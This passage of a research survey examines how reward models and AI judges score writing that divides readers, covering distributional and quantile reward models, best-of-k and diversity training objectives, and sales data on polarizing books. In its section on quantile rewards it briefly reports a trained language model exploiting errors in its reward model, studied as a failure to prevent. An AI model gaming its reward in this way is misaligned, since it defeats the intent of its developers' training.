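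Other rewards limited the influence of the aesthetic score. One broke each prompt into requirements that a judge model could check separately, so a beautiful picture that ignored the request would not get full marks. This addresses the conflict that Guo and colleagues describe, since a model that gives one overall score can rate a polished picture highly even if it doesn't follow the user's instructions. Another reward penalized errors such as extra fingers.

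The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from Krea 2's prompt expander, a language model that turns a user's short prompt into a detailed description for the image generator. Lee and colleagues trained it partly on the quality of the resulting pictures and found that such a model can settle on a single safe style that earns high rewards. To prevent this, they added a reward for visual differences among pictures from the same prompt. When they gradually reduced this reward during training, the pictures soon became less varied, so they kept it throughout. They publish no figures for the effect.

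Variety of this kind makes a user more likely to see an unusual picture, but the reward would be higher for four mildly different landscapes than for four similar ones, whether or not anyone loved any of them. Researchers have tried similar rewards for writing, with more detailed measurements.

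## Tests of reward models and AI judges on writing that divides readers

Some datasets of chatbot responses keep every annotator's judgment instead of only the majority's. Researchers can use them to compare how reward models treat responses that divided annotators and responses that annotators agreed on. The image studies did not separate the two.

### Confident scores for divided pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement between annotators in two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref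 and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 language model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Ideally, a reward model would give the two responses in a divided pair similar scores. The table shows HelpSteer2 results for a reward model that predicts ratings directly. It also shows how often an AI judge, a language model that compares both responses and can choose a tie, picked a winner.

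| Annotators' opinions of the pair | Average gap in predicted rating | AI judge names a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 1.57 | 65% |
| Disagree | 1.22 | 57% |
| Disagree, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 | 65% |
| Mostly call it a tie | 0.86 | 52% |

When annotators had strong opposing preferences, the average gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses was still 85% as large as when annotators agreed. The AI judge named a winner about as often whether annotators were divided or not. On MultiPref, it did so in 76% of strongly divided pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

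Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between two scores indicates a divided pair. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Their Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. All four values are below 0.5, so the gaps were, if anything, slightly larger for divided pairs.

This result is worse than the theory alone would predict. In the invented example, the model learns a modest gap of 0.41 between Split and Safe because many readers have compared those two stories. A reward model in use has to score new responses from their text, so it also has to recognize which texts will divide people. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority vote didn't solve this. It lowered the average predicted probability from 0.79 to 0.67 for the winners of MultiPref pairs on which annotators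 agreed, but AUROC stayed below 0.5.

The texts contain some clues about whether annotators will disagree. Models that predicted a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and one that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model predicted which response annotators preferred as accurately as an ordinary reward model did. A single score therefore discards information that a model can learn, although 0.65 is far from reliable.

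Most of this disagreement had little to do with literature. In the samples of divided pairs that the researchers examined, length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while aesthetic taste contributed to 14% and 22%, respectively. One dispute over taste concerned a recipe for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The results show that reward models favor one side of a divided pair too confidently, but they don't show which kind of response the models tend to favor, or whether it is the safer one.

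Zhang and colleagues suggest using their models to find divisive prompts and remove them from tests of general ability. They tried this on WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Of the 50 prompts their model rated most divisive, 21 raised the question of whether a chatbot should refuse, and eight were ambiguous. Removing such prompts makes sense in a test of general ability, but a fiction benchmark that did the same could lose the prompts most likely to produce a story with a cult following.

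### Twenty-five ratings for each response

Three to five annotators are too few to show whether readers form two camps. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings on a 1-to-5 scale for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests from real users, and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared people's average ratings with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, and with how predictable each response was to 56 language models.

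The scores followed people's ratings less closely where people disagreed. A reward model from the Tülu 3 project had a correlation of 0.46 with the average rating across all 750 responses, but only 0.32 among the 16% with the most disagreement. For GPT-4o as a judge, the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.37. Some reward models correlated weakly with human preferences even on the full set of pairs, with correlations ranging from 0.05 to 0.40.

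Part of the drop may occur because responses with very mixed ratings tend to have similar averages. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, for example, average 3. Any predictor will usually correlate less with averages that hardly differ. The same problem affects the paper's finding that correlations fall among responses of similar quality.

Shannon entropy, which Jiang and colleagues use to measure disagreement, also fits polarizing works poorly. It measures how evenly ratings are distributed among the five values but ignores how far apart those values are. A response that half the annotators rate 1 and half rate 5 has the same entropy as one that half rate 3 and half rate 4. Ratings spread evenly over all five values have more than twice that entropy. The group with the "most disagreement" could therefore leave out the most polarizing responses. For pairs, the paper uses a different formula,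 which is highest both when annotators split evenly and when all of them call the pair a tie.

A weaker correlation also doesn't show whether a model scores divisive responses too low or too high. With 25 ratings per response, researchers could check by running the test used on the LAPIS paintings.

### Expert and general readers

Another approach is to compare groups of readers who are likely to differ. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing and 516 general readers with college degrees. The MFA writers and three AI models from 2024 wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The MFA writers also served as the expert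 readers, but none judged their own work.

In the first test, the models received only a prompt with the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

| AI passages | Readers | Chance of preferring AI for quality | Chance of preferring AI for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a prompt | MFA-trained | 27% | 29% |
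| From a prompt | General | 57% | 51% |
| After fine-tuning | MFA-trained | 58% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | General | 70% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues give the predicted probabilities for the fine-tuned passages. The probabilities for the prompted passages can be calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which divide the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins. The human passage's odds are the inverse of the AI passage's odds, so the ratio is the square of the AI passage's odds. For example, MFA-trained readers' ratio for quality was 0.13. Its square root is 0.36, and odds of 0.36 to 1 correspond to a 27% chance that the AI passage wins.

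A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the experts' judgments of quality would score the prompted AI passages 1.02 below the human ones. A model fitted only to the general readers' judgments would score the AI passages 0.30 above the human ones. Three experts and 19 general readers judged each pair, so pooling their votes gives the AI passages a 53% win rate and a lead of 0.13. Policy training can amplify that lead. The pooled result looks like near-indifference, although the experts preferred the human passages by almost three to one.

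The result depends on who is in the pool. If the two groups carried equal weight, the AI passages would win 42% of the time and score 0.32 below the human ones. Experts supplied 14% of the judgments in this study, and the order would change at about 24%.

Recording each reader's training would not capture all of the disagreement, because general readers hardly agreed with one another about when the AI's passage was better. For the quality of prompted passages, their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for experts. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The general readers' low agreement could reflect strong opposing tastes or mere indifference.

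The conflict between the groups also depended on how the AI passages were produced. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages for quality, so pooling their preferences would hide only a difference in degree. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those the software rated as more machine-written, partly because of clichés, while general readers did not penalize them. Experts thus objected largely to a recognizable AI style. A cult novel is different, because its critics and admirers may be reacting to the same unusual feature.

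A public dispute about AI fiction shows why the blind design matters. In March 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a metafictional story about AI and grief written by an unreleased model. The novelist Jeanette Winterson praised it in the *Guardian*, while other writers found it hollow. All of them knew that an AI had written it, so their opinions of the story are hard to separate from their opinions of AI. Published reactions also come only from people who chose to comment and had somewhere to publish, so they can't show what share of ordinary readers loved or hated the story. Nor can they show how a reward model would have scored it.

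### Do judges prefer predictable writing?

Reward models might disadvantage experimental fiction if they favor familiar text. The 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* traces such a preference, which it calls typicality bias, to human annotators. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer responses to which an untuned language model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would therefore still favor conventional writing.

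The effect of such a bias on training follows from the formula for the best policy. Suppose familiarity adds α log π_ref(y) to a response's score, where α is the strength of the bias. The best policy then becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

If α equals β, this squares the starting odds between two equally good stories. A conventional story that was nine times as likely as an experimental one before training becomes 81 times as likely after it, even if no reader dislikes the experimental story.

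AI judges could make matters worse if they learned the same preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier findings that AI judges rate predictable text higher than people do and prefer a typical AI style to less predictable human stories. These findings concern finished models, so they don't show whether the preference comes from post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. To find out, Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through those stages.

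The researchers had each version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr write very short stories, then used another model to measure how surprising each token (a word or part of a word) was. Post-training made OLMo-2's stories 7 to 9% less surprising and Zephyr's about 24 to 25% less. Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other model family. The researchers estimated how much a story's predictability affected the judge's choice, controlling for differences in length.

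Post-training hardly changed the judges' preferences. When asked which story was better, OLMo-2 slightly favored predictable stories even before post-training, and its final version favored them only marginally more. Zephyr's final version slightly favored less predictable stories. No version's estimated preference for the predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. However, the study used only ten prompts, and its margin of error allows for growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

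This result doesn't refute typicality bias, because *Verbalized Sampling* concerns human annotators' choices, and Nik Khah and Bahreini tested general language models as judges. They did not test a reward model fitted directly to annotators' choices, which would have more opportunity to absorb the annotators' bias.

But the study casts doubt on preference data as the main cause of predictable writing in these two families. By the outside model's measure, nearly all of the drop in surprise came when the models were trained to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training slightly reversed the drop. Even so, each family's stories scored as more familiar to its own final model after preference training, so that stage did move the writing closer to a house style.

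Researchers also disagree about how narrow AI writing has become. Jiang and colleagues report that 25 models' metaphors for time fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 81% of the responses, a weaver in 14%, and many other images more rarely. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that the responses are concentrated, but they point out that nobody has collected comparable human answers and that people have likened time to a river since antiquity.

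### "Better" and "more creative"

The most serious problem Nik Khah and Bahreini found was with the word "creative". As a basic check, they asked each judge to choose the more creative of two texts, a story and the same words in random order. Before post-training, the models in both families chose the real story at least 88% of the time. After post-training, every version failed the check. Most did no better than chance because they tended to pick whichever text came first, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

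Every version passed when asked which text was better. But a developer who used one of these judges to reward creativity could end up rewarding gibberish, which would help experimental fiction no more than rewarding clichés would. The judges in both families have only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better when asked about creativity.

People also agree less about creativity than about other qualities. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three students of Korean language and literature score 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria. Their agreement on the total score was 0.61, where 1 is perfect, but it was below 0.2 for creativity and for natural phrasing. The AI essays outscored the student essays by 18 points out of 100. Correct spelling and suitable tone accounted for 45% of that gap, while the student essays scored higher on creative content.

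The sample included only six student essays, and the readers were also guessing which essays came from AI. Still, the example illustrates how a total score can favor qualities that readers easily agree on. A story that breaks formal rules on purpose would lose points for form with every reader, while its points for creativity would vary.

### When less predictable stories are broken

To test fairly whether a judge dislikes unpredictability, researchers need pairs of stories that are equally good but differ in how predictable they are. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create such pairs with the language model Zephyr and failed. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story did not make its writing less predictable. Increasing the randomness of its word choices made the writing less predictable but also damaged the stories. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed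 for centuries.

They also looked for natural variation among stories written at the normal setting. In one of the less predictable stories, a clock is a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next. The two researchers rated eight pairs from both methods without knowing which story in each pair was meant to be unpredictable. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, as did one of the eight more predictable stories. The researchers judged the more predictable story better in six of the eight pairs.

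A judge may therefore be right to mark down unpredictable stories. Eight pairs and two raters are too few to show how often this happens, and no AI judge read these pairs. The researchers' standard of quality also required a coherent, complete story that fits its prompt, which some deliberately experimental fiction would not meet. For example, a clock that changes its form could be a mistake in one story but intentional in another.

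Neither 2026 study of judging measured how readers divide over experimental fiction. Park and Han's readers scored school essays, and Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment had no human readers. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest using human-written stories with human quality ratings, which would make it easier to find stories that are both unpredictable and coherent. To test the effect on polarizing works, the dataset would also have to keep each reader's rating.

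## Training experiments with distributional, risk-seeking and diversity objectives

Several research groups have trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each output. Some have used that range to select outputs or train a policy, nearly always to avoid responses that might divide people. Other experiments reward the best of several drafts, or drafts that differ from one another, and usually start from one score per draft.

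### Learning a distribution from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each output A a mean score μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A. When a judge prefers A to B, the training penalty is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A wider spread brings the predicted split closer to even. An even split between two works could therefore come from equal means or wide spreads, and other comparisons help tell these cases apart. A work that splits judges evenly against both good and bad rivals must have a wide spread, because its mean could not be close to all of its rivals' means.

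A second version, called categorical, replaces the bell curve with a list of possible scores and a probability for each, so it can represent two peaks. The predicted chance that A wins is the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B, with ties counting half.

Both versions depend on assumptions that polarizing works can violate. One assumption concerns the shape of the distribution. In the invented example, Split beats Safe in 40% of comparisons. Even with the correct standard deviations, 2.94 for Split and 0 for Safe, the bell-curve model would have to put Split's mean 0.74 below Safe's to predict that 40%, although it is really 0.4 above. This happens because a bell curve has the same mean and median, whereas Split's median rating, 4, is below its mean.

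Another assumption is that the two scores in a comparison are independent, as if different readers had rated A and B, but the same reader judges both. If the categorical version had every rating distribution exactly right, it would predict that Split beats Shock 88% of the time. The true figure is 85%, because Shock's admirers are all among Split's critics. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method can recover the true distribution.

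To fix the scale of the means and spreads, Fang and colleagues use the two quality thresholds mentioned earlier. If z₁ and z₂ are the bell-curve positions that correspond to the shares of ratings above a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}$$

Split shows how much this relies on the bell curve. With thresholds of 5 and 8, 40% of readers are above each, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. This can't happen with a bell curve, which always puts some readers between the two thresholds. In the experiments on real data, the threshold labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so they added no information about what individual readers thought.

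### Favoring the worst ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on chatbot data in which some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful of two responses and others the less harmful one. The training data did not include which instruction applied. Because this source of disagreement is known, one can check whether the predicted spread responds to it.

They measured this with *r*², the share of the total variance that comes from differences between outputs' mean scores; the rest is the predicted spread within outputs. For the bell-curve version, *r*² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the instructions lowered *r*² in both versions, as it should. But the two versions gave very different values for the same data, so *r*² is better for comparing datasets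 under one model than for measuring how much people disagree.

The researchers then tested each reward model on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. They counted how often the model scored the harmful response higher. They also checked how well it picked the more helpful response to ordinary requests.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
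|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, usual score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, usual score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

"Lowest 1%" means that the researchers ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores. For the categorical version, this cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing helpfulness. The ordinary reward model's rate was 25.1%, so the improvement over it was smaller.

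In one example, a user asks for an article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The bell-curve model gives the harmful response a higher mean but also a wider spread, so its 1st percentile falls below that of the safe response. Scoring by the 99th percentile would instead widen the harmful response's lead.

Ranking by the lowest percentile is reasonable when low scores indicate harm, but it is the opposite of rewarding a work for its admirers. A story that a few readers detest would lose to one that nobody minds, however much other readers loved it. The experiment did not go beyond the reward model, so it doesn't show what a chatbot trained on the 1st percentile would write.

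### Quantile reward models

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a model to predict quantiles directly, using ratings instead of comparisons. To learn the 80th percentile, the penalty is 0.8 for each point by which a prediction is too low and 0.2 for each point by which it is too high. For Split, raising a prediction between 4 and 10 by one point reduces the penalty by 0.8 for each of the 40 admirers and increases it by 0.2 for each of the 60 critics. The total reduction is 32 and the total increase is 12, so the best prediction is 10. For the median, both penalties are 0.5, so the reduction is 20 and the increase is 30, and the best prediction is 4.

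Dorka's model predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and code style. A second network uses the prompt to assign a weight to each attribute. Each final quantile is the weighted sum of the attributes' corresponding quantiles.

This last step can make readers appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose half of a story's readers rate its plot 10 and its style 2, while the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every reader's overall rating is 6. Adding the quantiles with the same weights gives 2 at the 25th percentile and 10 at the 75th, because the calculation matches the highest plot ratings with the highest style ratings. To avoid this, the model would need to learn which ratings came from the same person.

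Dorka also leaves training on conflicting annotations of the same response to future work. The predicted spread therefore reflects how ratings vary among responses that have similar representations in the underlying language model. Some of that variation may come from differences in quality that those representations don't capture.

Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. A similar model that predicts one value per attribute scored 90.8, and the Bradley-Terry model Dorka built on scored 83.6. Dorka suspects that quantiles work better when labels conflict. But the benchmark uses only the mean of the predicted distribution, so it doesn't test whether the upper quantiles are accurate.

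Dorka then trained two chatbot policies. One maximized the mean predicted reward. The other maximized the average of −e^(−λr), an exponential utility with the sign reversed, which gives low scores extra weight. With λ = 0.2, converting the result back to the rating scale gives Split 5.6, below Safe's 6, compared with 7.3 under the version that favors high ratings. Dorka presents the penalty on disagreement as an advantage because even occasional bad responses can annoy a chatbot's users.

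By the end of training, the risk-averse policy had higher predicted rewards from the 5th to the 25th percentile and about the same mean. But the predicted rewards came from the same reward model used to train the policies. No readers checked whether the worst responses had really improved, or whether the policy had stopped writing some responses that people would have loved.

### Successors with better distributions

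*Diffusion Reward Models* uses a model that turns random noise into a score in several steps, guided by the prompt and the response. Running it 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form any number of clusters. The method doesn't assume a bell curve or predict a fixed list of quantiles.

The researchers compared these scores with repeated human ratings of chatbot responses. For helpfulness, the average distance between predicted and actual distributions was 0.80 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.03 for predicting the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the new model did better on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

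The predicted scores formed separate clusters for 63% of responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. A developer who used such clusters to find cult stories would get many false alarms.

A version of the model trained only on comparisons has no ratings, so its developers gave each preferred response an invented score and each rejected one a lower score, always with the same gap. Because these scores do not record how strongly readers felt, the version trained on ratings is more promising for upper-tail objectives.

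That version also did well as a training reward. A policy trained on it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a general chatbot test, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained on two single-score reward models. To select among several responses, the researchers scored each by its mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which improved accuracy by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points over using the mean alone. Many of the tasks had correct answers, so a wide spread could be a useful sign of error. The same formula would give Split a score of 5.2, below Safe.

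Fang and colleagues got a similar result when they compared several quantiles for selecting responses. Lower quantiles selected better responses, as scored by UltraRM-13b, a separate reward model they treated as ground truth. They also trained a small language model with their reward model, and its quality stayed stable, while one trained with the bell-curve model without thresholds soon got worse because it exploited errors in its reward.

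However, UltraRM gives each response one score, so it cannot show whether readers were divided. The result is good evidence that lower quantiles protect against mistakes in the reward model, but it provides little evidence about whether upper quantiles would find stories with devoted readers.

### Training for the best of several drafts

Risk-seeking training has a longer history outside language models. *Deep symbolic regression*, which Petersen and colleagues presented in 2021, searches for a formula that fits a dataset. The program writes a batch of formulas, scores them, and learns only from the top few percent. It uses the lowest score in that top group as the baseline, so a formula far above the cutoff gets a larger increase in probability than one that barely qualifies. The search needs only one excellent formula, so the quality of the rest doesn't matter.

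The max@k objective, the expected highest score among k drafts, has the same purpose. A simple way to train on it is as follows. The policy writes k drafts for a prompt, and the reward model scores them. For each draft, the training program calculates how much that draft raised the maximum:

$$c_i=\max(r_1,\ldots,r_k)-\max_{j\ne i}r_j$$

It then makes each draft more probable in proportion to its credit c_i. If four drafts score 2, 6, 6 and 9, the last gets a credit of 3 and the others get 0. Subtracting the maximum of the other drafts doesn't bias the training, because that maximum doesn't depend on the draft that receives the credit.

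The credit also explains why the policy may keep some variety. In the earlier choice between a style that always scores 6 and one that scores 9 or 2 with equal probability, the best policy with two drafts uses the unpredictable style six times in seven. It uses the steady style the rest of the time because a 6 is valuable when the other draft scores 2.

Bagirov and colleagues optimized max@k directly and found that continuous rewards were crucial. With a pass-or-fail score, a draft gets credit only if it passes and every other draft fails. If no draft passes, the scores don't show which came closest.

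The related pass@k objective is the chance that at least one of k drafts passes. If each draft passes with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With eight drafts, a small increase in p from 5% raises pass@8 about 90 times as much as the same increase from 50%. Training therefore concentrates on prompts the policy rarely gets right.

The applications described here are programming, mathematics and the search for formulas, where a program can check the answers. None involves stories or other creative work. Applying the method to fiction would require deciding whose ratings to use as scores.

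Suppose a policy writes Safe, Split and Shock as three drafts for one prompt. If the scores are mean ratings, Split gets a credit of 0.4 and the other two get nothing. If instead each reader rates all three drafts and the program calculates the credits separately for each reader before averaging, the result is very different:

| Draft | Credit from mean ratings | Average credit across readers |
|---|---|---|
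| Safe | 0 | 0.9 |
| Split | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Shock | 0 | 0.6 |

Split's 40 admirers would otherwise get a 6, so each adds 4 to Split's credit. Shock's 15 admirers each add 4 to Shock's credit for the same reason. Safe's credit comes from the 45 readers who love neither Split nor Shock and would otherwise get a 4. The second calculation, which trains the policy on the set objective, uses almost the same program as max@k.

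A careless version would have a different reader rate each draft and then take the highest rating. If the policy wrote Shock eight times and a random reader rated each copy, at least one reader would probably be an admirer, and the highest rating would average 7.5. Eight copies of Safe would score 6. Training would favor Shock, although 85% of readers hate it and eight copies are no better for them than one.

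### Training for difference

Diversity objectives have been tested more on creative writing. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of responses from a model and score them for quality. They choose the most unusual of the good responses as the preferred example and the most typical of the poor ones as the rejected example, then train on these pairs in the usual way. This increased the diversity of stories by 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard training.

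In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), Chung and colleagues instead give more weight to training examples that differ from other responses to the same prompt. The output of their best model, which has 8 billion parameters, matched the diversity of a collection of human writing and was close in quality to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A human evaluation supported these results.

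Both methods depend on how developers define a good response, because an unusual story must first pass the quality test or win its comparison. If the labels record only the majority's choice, Split always loses to Safe, so extra weight for unusual winners does not help Split.

*Creative Preference Optimization*, by Ismayilzada and colleagues, combines quality with separate measures of novelty, diversity and surprise. The training data draw on more than 200,000 rated human responses to creativity tests. The trained models outperformed GPT-4o in automatic and human evaluations. DARLING, by Li and colleagues, uses a learned classifier to detect when two responses differ in meaning, not just wording, and combines this measure with a quality reward. It improved quality and novelty on instruction-following and creative-writing tasks. Human evaluation makes some of these results more convincing,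 but a story that everyone finds decent can get the same average quality rating as one that a minority loves.

Newer work has tried to control how often a policy produces each kind of output. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, divide each draft's reward by a measure of how crowded its neighborhood is:

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i}{\rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\sum_j K(y_i,y_j)$$

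The function K is 1 for identical drafts and approaches 0 as drafts become more different. A draft unlike all the others has a density ρ of about 1, while each of seven near-identical drafts has a density of about 7. An earlier method with the same aim divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, but it counts exact repeats, which almost never occur among pictures or long texts.

The researchers first tested their method on a simple navigation task with four equally good destinations. Ordinary training sent every attempt to one of them. With density scaling, each destination received between 24% and 26% of attempts. The average reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59, because ordinary training had concentrated attempts tightly around the highest-reward point at one destination.

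They then trained a language model to rewrite prompts for an image generator, much as Krea did for its prompt expander. The rewards came from automatic measures of how well a picture matched its prompt and, in some runs, how attractive it was. The pictures and prompts became more diverse while matching the original requests well. This is useful evidence that a model can remain diverse after training, but the experiment covered only image generation, and the rewards did not include individual viewers' tastes.

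Proportional rewards would help Split. If the scores were mean ratings and the policy could write only Safe or Split, it would write Safe 48% of the time and Split 52%. But if it could write only Safe or a story that every reader rated 1, it would still write the bad story one time in seven. The method doesn't distinguish stories that are rare because few people have tried the style from stories that are rare because the style doesn't work, and it gives some probability to both.

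The shares also depend on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary in a Bradley-Terry model. With the pooled model's scores for the three stories, Shock would never appear because its score is 0, but adding 1 to every score would raise its share to 15%.

### A test with readers' ratings

None of these experiments trained a generator on the upper part of real readers' ratings. A modest study could do so by having one model write four short stories for each of 500 prompts and asking 20 readers per prompt to rate all four, which would take 40,000 ratings. Twenty readers would nearly always include at least one who admired a story like Shock.

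Before training anything, the researchers could choose the best of the four stories using ten readers' ratings and check the choice against the other ten readers' ratings. If the upper-tail average mostly selects careless 10s, the second group will not share the first group's enthusiasm. Asking some readers to rate the same stories again a few weeks later would help separate lasting taste from noise.

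Researchers could then train four copies of the model on the same stories. The first would learn to prefer the story with the highest win rate, the second the one with the highest mean rating, and the third the one with the highest mean rating among the 40% of readers who liked it most. The fourth would learn to prefer the most unusual story among those with an above-average mean rating. Comparing the third and fourth copies would show whether rewarding readers' enthusiasm adds anything beyond rewarding unusualness.

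Each copy would write one story for each of 100 new prompts, and 20 new readers would rate every story, for another 8,000 ratings. The main outcome would be the share of ratings that are 9 or 10, reported with the mean and the share of 1s and 2s. If the upper-tail copy earned more 9s and 10s than the copy trained on means, its objective would be better than averaging at producing stories that some readers love. If it earned only more 1s and 2s, its objective would have led to more strong dislike without more strong approval.

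Because the same readers rate all four stories for a prompt, the researchers could also train a fifth copy on each reader's favorite without collecting more training data. To test it, they would need a different design in which each new reader rates several of its stories. They could then compare the readers' favorites with the favorites from equally large sets written by the other copies.

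## Sales records and consumer experiments on divided ratings

Online shops publish ratings next to the products they sell, so researchers can check whether works that divide people sell better or worse than works people agree about. They usually measure division by rating dispersion, which is how widely the ratings are spread. When a novel's ratings are spread out because readers differ in taste, the spread is a sign that the book has admirers and that the next buyer may become one. But a wide spread can also come from a defect, such as a chapter missing from half the copies, which is a reason not to buy the book. Dispersion also depends on the rating scale and on who leaves a rating.

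### A model of the niche book

Sun (2012), in *How Does the Variance of Product Ratings Matter?*, models shoppers who learn about a product from earlier buyers' ratings. A book, for example, has a quality *v*, which all readers value, and a mismatch cost *t*, the enjoyment a reader loses per unit of distance between the book and their taste. A reader at distance *x* from the book's ideal reader therefore gets enjoyment *v* − *tx*. Good prose raises *v*, while violent or salacious content, which some people love and others hate, raises *t*.

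The first buyers are the readers closest to the book, from distance 0 up to some distance D. Each gives a rating equal to his or her enjoyment, so the ratings spread evenly from *v* − *t*D to *v*. Their mean M and variance V are

$$M=v-\tfrac{1}{2}tD,\qquad V=\tfrac{1}{12}(tD)^2$$

Later shoppers can see M and V and estimate D from the sales rank, which lets them work out the other two quantities:

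$$v=M+\sqrt{3V},\qquad t=\frac{2\sqrt{3V}}{D}$$

Here √(3V) is half the distance between the lowest and highest ratings. Suppose two books both average 3 stars. If every reader gives the first book a 3, its ideal reader can expect a 3. If the second book's ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, its ideal reader can expect a 5. When the means are equal, a higher variance therefore indicates both higher quality and a higher mismatch cost, as with a good niche book.

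The inference assumes that ratings are evenly spread. In the invented example, the formula gives a best rating of 7.9 for Shock, although its admirers gave it a 10, and 11.5 for Split, which is above the top of the scale.

A wider spread of ratings attracts buyers when the average reader wouldn't find a book worth its price, because only enthusiasts buy it and a wider spread means more of them. When the average reader would find it worth the price, a wider spread mostly drives people away. Suppose ratings are spread evenly from 2 to 4 for one book and from 1 to 5 for another. If the price is worth 4 points of enjoyment, no readers with tastes like the early buyers' would buy the first book, but a quarter would buy the second. If the price is worth 2 points, all of them would buy the first and only three quarters would buy the second.

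As in Johnson and Myatt's analysis, a seller who can change the price may do well with either a very narrow or a very wide spread. In Sun's model, ratings can be negative because they measure enjoyment compared with not having the book. Suppose three books all average 2, with ratings from 1 to 3, from 0 to 4 and from −2 to 6. At the most profitable prices, the third book sells half as many copies as the first at twice the price, so the two earn the same. The middle book earns 11% less. Copies sold can therefore understate how much a divisive book earns for its publisher.

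### Book sales on two websites

Sun tested the prediction about sales with books on Amazon and Barnes & Noble. Sun started with 3,828 random titles from a bestseller list, of which 667 had complete data on both sites in January and May 2009. For each book, Sun measured how the gap between its two sales ranks changed from January to May and compared this with the changes in its ratings. A newspaper review would affect sales on both sites, so comparing the sites removes much of its influence. Comparing the dates removes lasting differences between the sites' customers, such as Amazon customers' greater liking for computer books.

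A higher average rating on Amazon went with better sales there for nearly all the books. The effect of the standard deviation depended on the average:

$$\text{change in log sales rank per extra point of standard deviation}=-2.562+0.627\times\text{average rating}$$

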